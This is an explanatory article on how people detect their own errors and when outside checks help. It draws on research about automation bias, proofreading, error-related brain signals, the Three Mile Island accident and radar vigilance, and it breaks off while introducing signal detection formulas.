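# Automation bias and the limits of self-supervision: why people rely on tools to catch their own errors

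## Self-checks, outside checks and the terms used to compare them

People sometimes write in an email that a report is attached and then forget to attach it. A sender who rereads the message may not notice the error, because the text itself is fine. For years the recipients caught it instead. *Sorry I forgot the attachment* (Dredze and Pereira, 2006) describes the wave of emails they sent back to tell the sender. In September 2008 Google's Gmail began offering an optional tool called the Forgotten Attachment Detector, which Kotker had built as a summer intern (*New in Labs*, Kotker, 2008). The tool shows an alert when a message mentions an attachment but has none.

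A self-check is a person's own attempt to find errors in what they have done or decided. An outside check comes from anything else, whether another person, a rule, a device or a program. Many kinds of work depend on outside checks. A proofreader goes over a writer's copy, and a hospital scanner compares the barcode on a drug with the one on the patient's wrist. Outside checks cost money, take time and interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. They also introduce automation bias, in which people stop looking for errors because they count on a machine to find them. Anyone who designs such work therefore has to ask when replacing a self-check with an outside check works better than asking the person to take more care.

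### How a self-check works

The psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 errors, from kitchen accidents to the errors of pilots. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he argued that people can detect their own errors only by comparing what they expected to happen with what did happen and finding a difference. The comparison can be very fast. One person in the collection stopped just before pouring tea into an open can of tomatoes next to the cup.

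The comparison is difficult because people form intentions in general terms but carry them out through specific actions. A driver who intends to go home moves the right hand down and the left hand up on the steering wheel, and nothing in that movement shows whether it leads home. Norman therefore supposed that people run many comparisons at once, each at its own level. In speech, one checks pronunciation, another the choice of words, and another meaning. An error at one level can pass the comparisons at all the others. A driver in the collection wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept repeating it with growing frustration to the baffled passenger. On Norman's account, the driver's monitoring correctly confirmed that the word came out properly.

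If the intention itself is wrong, a self-check finds no error, because the action matches the intention. Extra care doesn't help much, since a careful person compares the work more thoroughly with the same wrong standard.

A self-check can also fail when the intention is right, because the same person has to remember both what they meant to do and what they did. Someone told Norman about describing a boat that nearly hit a water skier and saying "car" instead of "boat". A listener pointed out the error, but the speaker did not believe it until another listener confirmed it. The speaker had apparently remembered the intended sentence instead of the spoken one. The sender of the email makes much the same mistake, remembering the plan to attach the file and believing it was attached.

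### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by where they arise between intention and result, and he gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. In a slip, the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug but writes 5. In a lapse, the person forgets an intended step, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease.

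The written record may not show whether an error was a slip or a mistake. A prescription for 5 milligrams is a slip if the physician meant 0.5, and a mistake if the physician believed that 5 was the right dose. Rereading can catch the slip because the physician still has the right dose in mind, but a physician who believes 5 is right will see nothing to correct.

The forgotten attachment is a lapse. Lapses are also hard to notice. Norman, who counted them among slips, pointed out that a forgotten action leaves little sign of the error for either the person or an onlooker. According to Reason, omissions are the most frequent type of error, and a step can drop out during planning, in memory, during the action or at the final check.

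Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and "even when detected they can be a matter of ...", as Reason writes in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The other two kinds of error mostly don't raise this difficulty. Nobody disputes that an attachment is missing once someone points it out, but a physician may well defend a choice of formula that a colleague questions.

### Four kinds of outside check

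Outside checks differ in when they act and in how much they still ask of the person who made the error.

A second person can compare the work with an intention of their own, which is what detecting a mistake requires. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, report that people who have misdiagnosed a problem often stay fixed on their first picture of it until a "new mind" arrives. Slips can be easier for the person who made them to detect. If someone means to make coffee but makes tea, nothing looks odd to an observer, and usually only the person who made it can tell that it was an error. Consistent with this, experiments by Doireau and colleagues in 1997, summarised by Blavier and colleagues, found that observers detected mistakes more easily than slips. However, the rate of detection by another person was only about 30%.

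A warning is a signal that the person is free to ignore. Google's *Prevent accidental disclosures with new Reply All warnings in Gmail* (2026) describes an example. When someone who received a message by blind copy presses "Reply All", a banner appears, warning that the reply will show everyone that this person was included, but the person can still send it.

A warning in effect prompts one more self-check, and it helps most when it supplies a fact the person had overlooked, as the Gmail banner does. A bare "are you sure?" adds no new fact. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta show a user who tells a computer to delete a file named "masterpiece", answers yes to two requests for confirmation, and only afterwards sees what has happened. Both requests led the user to check the same intention, so the answer didn't change.

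Checks can also go wrong in two measurable ways. The miss rate is the share of real errors that a check lets through, and a false alarm is a warning where there is no error. *Intelligent Email* (Dredze, Brooks and colleagues, 2008) measured both for attachments, using 15,000 messages sent by employees of the energy company Enron, 1,020 of which had a document attached. A simple rule that flagged every message containing a form of the word "attach" found 45% of the messages with attachments, a miss rate of 55%. About 18% of the messages it flagged had no attachment and were counted as false alarms. A program that learned from earlier mail found 67%, with a similar proportion of false alarms. Some of these false alarms may have been correct warnings, because a message that said "attached" but was sent without the file would have been counted as one.

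An enforced stop blocks or halts an action without needing the person's agreement. Many cars will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake, and a locked door will not open with the wrong key. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, studied nearly 600 errors that people had recorded in diaries. She found that people discovered their errors in three broad ways, through the feel or look of the action itself, through its outcome, or through obstacles like these, which she called limiting functions. An enforced stop works as well on a distracted person as on an attentive one, which no warning is certain to do. However, its designers have to define the error beforehand, and the stop still blocks the action on the rare occasion when it is the right one.

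A later audit examines work after it is finished. Reason describes how airlines use computers to scan flight recordings for heavy landings and for approaches that were too fast or too slow. This is too late to help the recorded flight, but an audit combines many people's errors and so reveals patterns that no single error would. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. Reason took this as evidence that the trouble lay more in the signals' position and visibility than in a group of error-prone drivers.

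### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias means giving a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, more weight than the other available evidence warrants. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two resulting errors. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice from the machine without checking it against other sources, as when a writer lets a spell-checker "correct" a surname that was already right. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because no red line appeared under it. Researchers have produced both errors in experiments with pilots and doctors.

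A related term is automation complacency, which usually refers to poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

Relying on a tool is not in itself a bias. Someone who accepts a calculator's long division is behaving sensibly, and would probably introduce errors by redoing it on paper. People can also trust a good tool too little. Romeo and Conti describe the ideal as calibrated trust, in which people rely on automation only when its information is accurate. Nobody can know in advance when that will be, so people can only match their reliance to the tool's record on similar cases and any other available evidence. A bad outcome therefore does not prove bias, because a person may follow a tool with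 an excellent record, have no evidence against it, and be unlucky.

The attachment rule illustrates how much the absence of an alert should reassure a user. Suppose 2% of someone's outgoing messages lack a file the sender meant to include. If their wording resembles that of the Enron mail, the rule misses 55% of these messages, so a message that triggers no alert still has about a 1.1% chance of lacking the intended file. The risk is nearly halved, but a sender who treats the absence of an alert as proof that the file is attached relies on it too much, especially when a glance at the screen would settle the matter.

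A system's good performance can make overreliance on it worse. Romeo and Conti cite earlier findings that people often stop evaluating a system critically once they see it as highly reliable, and that undue trust grows as its output becomes harder to verify.

### The arithmetic of two checks

An outside check on top of a self-check gives two chances to catch each error. What this is worth depends on the two miss rates, m₁ and m₂, and on the independence of the checks, the degree to which one check's misses are unrelated to the other's. If they are fully independent, both checks miss a given error with probability

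m₁ × m₂

Real checks often share blind spots. The correlation between their misses, φ, is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two checks miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss is then

m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. An event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

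Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If they are independent, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The square root in the second formula is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, and 12% get through. At a correlation of 1, 20% get through because the second check catches none of the errors the first one misses.

The first check misses 200 of every 1,000 errors. An independent second check lets 40 of those through, while the correlated one lets through 120, or 60%, although it misses only 20% of all errors. A much cruder check could do as well if its failures were unrelated to those of the first. The "attach" rule, for example, fails to catch 55% of missing files. Paired with a sender who overlooks 20% of them, it would let 11% through if the two were independent, slightly less than the 12% let through by the two better but correlated checks.

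Rereading one's own work is a second check with a high φ, since a wrong belief survives both readings. A second person with the same training and assumptions may not be much more independent. Being more careful lowers m₁, but a person would have to eliminate four-fifths of their misses to cut it from 20% to 4% by care alone.

The formula treats m₁ as fixed, but automation bias may raise it. Suppose the sender comes to rely on the "attach" rule and now overlooks 40% of missing files instead of 20%. Even if the sender's and the rule's misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.55 = 22% of missing files go uncaught, compared with 20% before the rule existed. With a tool that misses only 20%, the same inattentive sender would let 8% through, still far fewer than a careful sender with no tool.

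## Typists and proofreaders: missing errors in one's own work

A computer can record every keystroke a typist makes and change what the typist sees, which makes typing useful for studying how people check their own work. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type single words while a program recorded their keystrokes and secretly altered some of what appeared on the screen. Sometimes the program corrected an error the typist had made, and sometimes it inserted an error into a word the typist had typed correctly.

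When Logan and Crump asked the typists how they had done, the typists judged by what was on the screen. They took credit for the words the program had corrected and accepted blame for the errors it had inserted. But they slowed down just after hitting a wrong key, as typists normally do, even when the program had hidden the error. They did not slow down after the errors the program had inserted.

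If a single process had both slowed the typists' hands and determined their answers, the slowing and the answers should have agreed. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors at two levels, by comparing the word on the screen with the word they intended and by monitoring their keystrokes. Norman had inferred something similar from everyday anecdotes, but here the two levels gave opposite results for the same word.

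In a further experiment, Logan and Crump warned the typists that the program might insert or correct errors, and they still tended to take credit for the words it had corrected. A lack of reason to suspect the computer therefore does not seem to fully explain their mistake. Software that silently corrects typing may lead people to overestimate their accuracy.

### Is one's own text harder to proofread?

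Many writers believe that they are the worst proofreaders of their own work, and experiments give this some support. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and proofread it 20 minutes later for planted errors such as "student like". They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students. However, students who had first read a clean copy of someone else's essay found more errors in it than in an essay they had never seen. Results from a two-week delay between writing and proofreading suggested that writers did worse because they were extremely familiar with a text they had just written, not because they had written it themselves.

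In 1983, the psychologist Betty Ann Levy found that people with limited time detected more misspellings in passages they knew than in new ones. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in that work and found that people caught errors faster and more accurately in familiar text. In *Processing changes across reading encounters*, familiarity also helped people detect wrong words that broke the grammar or sense of a passage.

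In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead tested whether readers speed up on a familiar text by skipping over the print. People read the same text four or five times, crossing out misspellings that differed each time. They got faster, and their detection of errors stayed level or improved.

In *Revisiting the Self-Generation Effect in Proofreading*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker while students proofread their own essays and other people's. In the first experiment, the students did no worse on their own essays. In the second, students first studied their own essays to become overfamiliar with them. They then did slightly worse on their own work, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't rule out a small disadvantage, but experiments designed to find one should have detected it if it were large.

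Burgoyne and colleagues also found that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, predicted success at proofreading, while reading comprehension, working memory and processing speed did not. Students who spent longer on the task, and whose eyes stopped on the text more often, found more errors. This is only a correlation, and students who care about accuracy may also be better at spotting errors for other reasons.

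People are also poor judges of how well they have proofread. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, younger and older adults found errors equally well, and both groups were overconfident about their performance. A writer's confidence that a page has no errors is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### How the brain signals an error

About 50 milliseconds after a person presses a wrong key in a fast task, electrodes over the front and middle of the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage called the error-related negativity. Researchers trace it to the medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. A second signal, the error positivity, appears further back on the head 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error. It is usually larger when people report the error than when they don't, while the early signal has a much weaker link with awareness.

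Researchers disagree about what the early signal represents. It may reflect a mismatch between the actual and the correct response, a conflict between two competing responses, or an outcome worse than the brain had predicted. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that all of these accounts require the brain to represent the correct response. To create a situation in which it could not, they asked participants to identify the middle letter in a row of seven and ignore the six identical letters around it. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter, so nobody could know the right answer, but participants did know that the answer matching the outer letters was always wrong.

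Most participants could report when they had given the forbidden answer. These reports came with an error positivity but no error-related negativity. People can therefore notice an error without knowing the right answer, provided they know a rule that the error breaks. In the same way, a writer may notice that a spelling looks wrong without knowing the correct one.

Whether a person notices an error seems to depend on how much evidence of it builds up. *Error awareness and the insula* lists several possible sources of this evidence, including a conflict between two responses, the feel of a movement and the sight of its result. If the total stays below a threshold, the person does not notice the error, even though the brain has registered some evidence of it. The threshold can also move. In an earlier experiment by Steinhauser and Yeung, participants who were led to apply a stricter standard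 for reporting errors reported fewer of them, but the error positivity did not shrink.

Some errors go unnoticed because people correct them so quickly. People told to look away from a sudden mark on a screen sometimes look towards it, and they are unaware of about half of these errors. They are less likely to notice an error if their eyes have already corrected it. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found something similar in typing. They collected nearly 15,000 errors from people who heard words and had 1.8 seconds to type each one. When typists made an error in a word and pressed backspace while typing it, they reported no error 19% of the time in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

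In the second experiment, Pinet and Nozari then asked these typists directly whether they had tried to correct anything. In 61% of cases, the typists still said no. The unreported corrections were no rarer at the beginnings and ends of words, the parts of a sequence people usually remember best, which suggests that the typists hadn't simply noticed the corrections and then forgotten them. Typists also made these corrections faster, striking the key after the backspace in about 164 milliseconds on average, compared with 182 for the corrections they reported. Pinet and Nozari suggest that a correction can be over before the typist attends to it.

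All these figures depend on how researchers ask people to report their errors. Some experiments give people a button to press only when they notice an error. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* warns that this may inflate the count of unnoticed errors, because a person with a vague sense that something went wrong may not bother to press it.

### Noticing errors in a hurry

Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, found that people did not notice fewer of their errors when they were hurried. Eighteen people judged which of two speckled boxes was brighter, then pressed a key if they thought they had chosen wrongly. In one part they had to answer about 50 milliseconds faster than usual, and in the other they could take about 50 milliseconds longer than usual.

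| | More time | Less time |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that were wrong | 21.5% | 33.1% |
| Wrong choices that people reported | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| Unnoticed errors per 100 choices (calculated from the rows above) | about 5 | about 6 |

Hurried people made many more errors but reported at least as large a share of them. The increase in that share was not quite statistically significant. The error positivity was larger under time pressure, while the error-related negativity did not differ reliably.

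A hasty error can be easier to notice than a considered one. Steinhauser and Yeung attribute this to what happens after the key press. When a hurried person answers on little evidence, the brain keeps processing the picture, and the right answer often emerges a moment later and contradicts the one given. A person who waits for more evidence and still answers wrongly has usually accumulated stronger evidence for the wrong answer, so the contradiction comes later and is weaker.

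Earlier experiments found larger error signals when researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. Steinhauser and Yeung point out that such instructions also change how people direct their attention and how much an error matters to them. To avoid this, they mentioned only response times in their instructions. Other experiments also suggest that making errors and noticing them are partly separate processes. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* (2026), one change to a task altered how many errors people detected without altering their accuracy, and another did the reverse.

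Across Pinet and Nozari's two experiments, typists noticed but did not try to correct about 39% of their errors, and neither noticed nor corrected another 28%. Some of the 39% probably went uncorrected because typists ran out of time, especially since the researchers counted unfinished words as errors. But every typist had the same deadline, so the experiments cannot show how many more errors they would have corrected with extra time.

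Hurrying the work is also different from hurrying the check. Steinhauser and Yeung's participants had to choose quickly, but after a half-second pause they had a full second to report an error. Someone rushing to send a document may not reread it at all. Students who proofread for longer caught more errors, which suggests that rushing the check does more harm than rushing the work. Tiredness may add to the harm. In *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting*, the share of words that young typists left with errors rose from 1.8% to 2.7% over two hours.

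### "The brain sees what it meant to write"

A popular explanation for overlooked typos is that writers know their own text so well that they remember the word they meant to write and don't notice the wrong one on the page.

Levy's experiments mostly show that people get better at finding errors as they come to know a text. This counts against the popular explanation that people miss errors mainly because they see what they expect to see. Levy, Nicholls and Kohen found that schoolchildren, both good and poor readers, read a text faster and detected errors better on later readings. They took this as evidence against the theory that fluent readers only sample the print and fill in the rest from memory. Logan and Crump's typists don't fit the popular explanation well either. They had meant to type the right word and had typed it, yet they noticed the inserted error and blamed themselves. But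 they were looking at single words, which are much easier to inspect than a page of prose.

Expectation affects proofreading, but much of it comes from knowing the language rather than from remembering what one wrote. Proofreaders are slower and less accurate with common words and with sentences that make the next word easy to predict. People searching a text for a given letter also tend to overlook it in very common words such as "the". In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched both their own essay and a stranger's for a target letter. They showed the same tendency in both essays but missed fewer letters in their own.

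So the popular explanation accounts for at most a small part of why people miss errors in their own work. It may apply when writers reread something they have just finished, as with the essays proofread after 20 minutes.

Researchers planted the errors in these essays, so the writers generally knew the right word. The results therefore don't cover mistakes that come from misunderstanding a word, such as using "infer" to mean "imply". Those mistakes still call for a second reader.

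### What spelling checkers catch and miss

A basic spelling checker compares each word with a list. It flags "trcak" because the list has no such word, but passes "trial" where the writer meant "trail". It also flags correct words that aren't on the list, such as surnames.

Human readers also have more trouble with wrong words. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (2014), which used pairs like these, readers gave more weight to the sentence around a word when looking for real but unintended words, but not when looking for non-words. Burgoyne and colleagues found that students detected wrong words less often than misspellings, and missed more errors in function words such as "of" and "the" than in content words.

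Spelling checkers miss a kind of error that authors also tend to miss, so their misses are not independent. Suppose a draft contains 60 misspellings and 40 wrong words that are spelled correctly, and its author overlooks 10% of the misspellings and 40% of the wrong words. The author alone misses 22 errors. A checker that flags every misspelling and no wrong words cuts this to 16. If the checker instead missed 40 of the 100 errors at random, only about 9 would remain.

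Programs that consider the whole sentence can do better, because "a trial through the woods" is an unlikely phrase. But a wrong date or a missing "not" can leave an ordinary sentence. To catch that kind of error, a program needs something to compare the sentence with, such as the original invitation or the writer's notes.

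## Three Mile Island: a wrong diagnosis that its makers did not detect

On the morning of 28 March 1979, the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, misunderstood what was happening inside it. Unlike a writer who overlooks a typo but usually knows the right word, they did not know the correct diagnosis. For more than two hours, cooling water escaped through a valve they believed was shut. Most of what they did would have made sense if their diagnosis had been right.

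### The first minutes

Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped automatically into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay produced about 6% as much heat as the reaction had, so the core still needed water.

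The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel correctly showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light did not indicate the valve's position.

The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. That morning the level rose while the pressure fell. About two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps started automatically, adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators' training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, an operator, thought the pumps were adding too much. About two and a half minutes after they started, he shut one off and cut the other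 to less than 100 gallons a minute.

In fact, the system was losing water. About five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The level there kept rising as the reactor emptied, so the operators drained off still more water.

The automatic equipment had responded correctly, but the operators overrode it because of a wrong diagnosis. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have remained minor.

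Over the next hour and a half, the crew had several more chances to notice the leak:

| Sign | What it indicated | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| The drain pipe from the relief valve reached 285°F | The valve was open; one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of this | They put it down to a small, long-standing leak and leftover heat |
| More than six feet of water collected in a pit in the reactor building | Water was escaping from the system | They did not know where it came from, and stopped pumping it out |
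| Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | Steam was displacing water around the fuel | They did not recognise what it meant |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They feared damage and shut the pumps off |

### Who closed the valve

A backup valve, the block valve, could stop the leak if the relief valve stuck open. The operators closed it at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Accounts differ on whose idea this was.

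Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, joined a conference call shortly after 6:00 a.m. and asked whether the block valve was shut. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, didn't know and sent someone to find out. Rogers soon heard that it was shut. In his testimony, Frederick gave two other explanations for why the valve was closed. In one, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. In the other, the crew could think of nothing else to do.

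Either Rogers, by telephone, or the incoming supervisor may therefore have solved the problem as a newcomer, but the testimony is inconclusive. Arriving late didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Kunder reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. and saw a high water level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen, yet the valve stayed open for another hour and a half. He had come in after a phone call about a turbine failure and a reactor shutdown, so he had already heard part of the crew's account.

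If Frederick's second explanation is right, the crew stopped the leak without having diagnosed it. After closing the valve, they waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up, although by 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water.

### How a wrong diagnosis filters later evidence

In *Perspectives on Human Error*, David Woods and Richard Cook call it "fixation" when people keep to a wrong assessment despite opportunities to revise it. They name Three Mile Island as an apparent example. In their account, the first assessment usually fits the limited information available at the time. It then affects how people interpret later evidence, and they miss, discount or reinterpret whatever contradicts it.

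For example, the shift supervisor, William Zewe, relied on accurate information when he dismissed a high temperature reading from the drain pipe that should have warned him. He had seen readings of around 200°F before the accident because a valve had been leaking slightly. He also knew that the relief valve had just opened, so he expected the pipe to take time to cool.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), a review of research on human error, treats noticing something and making sense of it as separate functions that can each fail. The crew at Three Mile Island noticed the hot pipe and the water in the pit but failed to make sense of them, so telling them to pay closer attention to the instruments might not have helped much.

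People can dismiss a large amount of evidence one piece at a time. Suppose an operator starts out thinking that the odds are 50 to 1 that a valve is shut. Six signs then appear, each three times as likely if the valve is open. Any one of them lowers the odds only to about 17 to 1, so the operator can reasonably look for an innocent explanation. But if the signs are independent, all six together multiply the odds that the valve is open by 3⁶, or 729, which brings them to about 15 to 1. An operator who explains away each sign and then returns to the original 50 to 1 never reaches that conclusion, though someone who sees all six at once may reach it quickly.

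Some persistence with a diagnosis is necessary. Woods and Cook point out that people who turn to every new signal may never form a coherent picture of the situation. They also warn that knowing how an accident ended makes the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was. In one study they cite, anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the patient had a bad outcome.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes, which made it harder for the crew to put the evidence together. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust said later, because it gave them no useful information. Woods and Cook explain that one fault in a tightly connected system can set off many disturbances, so people have more to monitor and discuss when they have the least time. Stanton (1994) notes that incidents often begin in a familiar way but rarely continue predictably. The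 first few alarms may therefore suggest a familiar problem that is not the real one.

The contribution of stress is harder to judge. Zewe based his explanation for the hot pipe on real experience of the plant. It doesn't sound like panic, and a calm person could have made the same error.

Training probably mattered more. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article on the website Atomic Insights, accepts that the operators made errors but objects to summarising the accident as "operator error". All four men who handled the early stages had trained with the same two companies, and none of them recognised the leak. They had learned the same misleading rule, so they were probably not independent checks on one another.

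### Do other people correct their own diagnoses?

Blavier and colleagues report that it often takes a "new mind" to correct a misdiagnosis, a finding from Woods's 1984 study of simulated plant emergencies. Operators in that study could easily detect their own slips. *Behind Human Error* (Woods and colleagues, 1994) describes a later synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, in which wrong assessments were also corrected mainly by fellow crew members who brought a fresh point of view. The same person led this overlapping research, so the findings are not independent confirmations.

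People working alone on calmer tasks do detect many of their own mistakes. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes two experiments. In one, by Allwood, 16 people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one. In the other, by Rizzo and colleagues, people searched a computer database under two conditions. They missed 16% of slips and lapses and 18% of mistakes on unfamiliar problems in one condition, and 5% and 32% in the other. Mistakes seem harder to detect on the whole, but the gap depends heavily on the task.

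Alexander also studied errors in airline cockpits, using 245 reports that crew members had filed with a confidential US reporting system. She classified the errors and recorded who had caught them:

| Who caught the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Another crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

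Air traffic control caught most of the lapses and mistakes, but also most of the slips, and the differences between the three types were not statistically significant. Alexander suggests that pilots correct most slips before they lead to anything worth reporting. Slips made up only a fifth of the errors in her sample, which fits her explanation, but the reports can't confirm it because they leave out the errors that pilots corrected at once.

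Alexander found a clearer difference when she grouped the errors by the kind of thinking involved. Pilots caught 12 of the 24 errors they made while working out a problem they had no rule for, but only 3 of the 29 they made by using a rule that was wrong or did not fit the situation. These numbers are small. The operators at Three Mile Island made an error similar to the second kind when they followed the rule against letting the system fill.

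Besides having a fresh point of view, controllers know which altitude they assigned and can see the altitude at which the aircraft is flying. A pilot who has misheard the instruction will compare the altimeter with the wrong number and find that the two match.

Even so, the reports probably exaggerate the controllers' share. Pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting an unintentional violation within ten days, so they have most reason to report an error when a controller has already noticed it. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, cited in *Behind Human Error*, argued more generally that counts of "human error" in incident reports are counts of errors that nobody caught in time. We can't learn from them how often people make errors or what share they correct themselves.

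Reports also leave out errors that nobody notices. In a 1962 study that Alexander describes, an observer saw nine hospital nurses make 93 medication errors without noticing any of them. The researchers estimated from this that about 51,000 errors occurred in a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

### Checks added after the accident

After the accident, American nuclear plants added a technical adviser outside the operating crew, who could assess an emergency while others worked the controls. The evidence on fresh points of view supports this idea only indirectly. An adviser who shares the crew's training and hears their diagnosis first may repeat it, as Kunder perhaps did. Alternatively, Woods and Cook suggest giving one person or group the job of criticising everyone else's assessment. This critic can be there from the start but must be willing to disagree.

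Plants also adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, in which operators respond to readings such as pressure and temperature without first working out what has broken. At Three Mile Island, a rule to keep the emergency pumps running whenever the pressure fell too low could have protected the core even if nobody had suspected the relief valve. These procedures make a correct diagnosis less important, which is useful if people rarely correct a wrong one.

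Prescriptive procedures don't make diagnosis unnecessary. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put crews from two plants through difficult simulated emergencies to study the role of diagnosis when operators follow such procedures. Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, reanalysed simulator data from five crews of licensed operators to examine what happens when procedures are not sufficient. They found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some operators also made errors because they applied knowledge of their own plant to a simulated plant that worked differently. Five crews are too few to show how common these problems are, but even these experienced operators had them.

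New displays were another response to the accident. Woods and Cook argue that poor feedback about the state of a system often contributes to fixation, and that better displays of that state can help. But progress in replacing old control rooms was slow. Idaho National Laboratory noted that none of the 99 commercial nuclear plants then operating in the United States had completed a full-scale modernisation of its control room.

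A display of the relief valve's actual position would have directly corrected the operators' false belief. More accurate readings of other conditions might have helped less. When Frederick heard about the water in the reactor building, he checked the figure on the control room computer and got the same number, but he still didn't know where the water was coming from.

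## Radar watches and baggage screening: attention during long, quiet tasks

The operators at Three Mile Island had to make sense of about 100 alarms within minutes, whereas a radar operator may watch a screen for hours while almost nothing happens and still miss the one event that matters. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the airmen had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

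### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, which the participant had to report. Some accounts give 12 double jumps in 20 minutes and others 12 in 30, so at most one movement in 100 was a double jump.

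In a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, he found a small loss that was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes. He also complained that researchers usually averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch when performance changes fastest.

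Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored one group's performance completely. A second group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message and did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour, urging them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

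Shalev describes the telephone message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat the call as an interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call was both, so it can't show on its own which mattered. But the danger zone gave people a reason to take more care without interrupting the watch, and it failed. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline over time, so a lack of conscience is an unlikely cause.

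### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or may now want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the watcher reports as signals.

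The theory assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength. Signals make stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the watcher has to set a threshold and report whatever exceeds it. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

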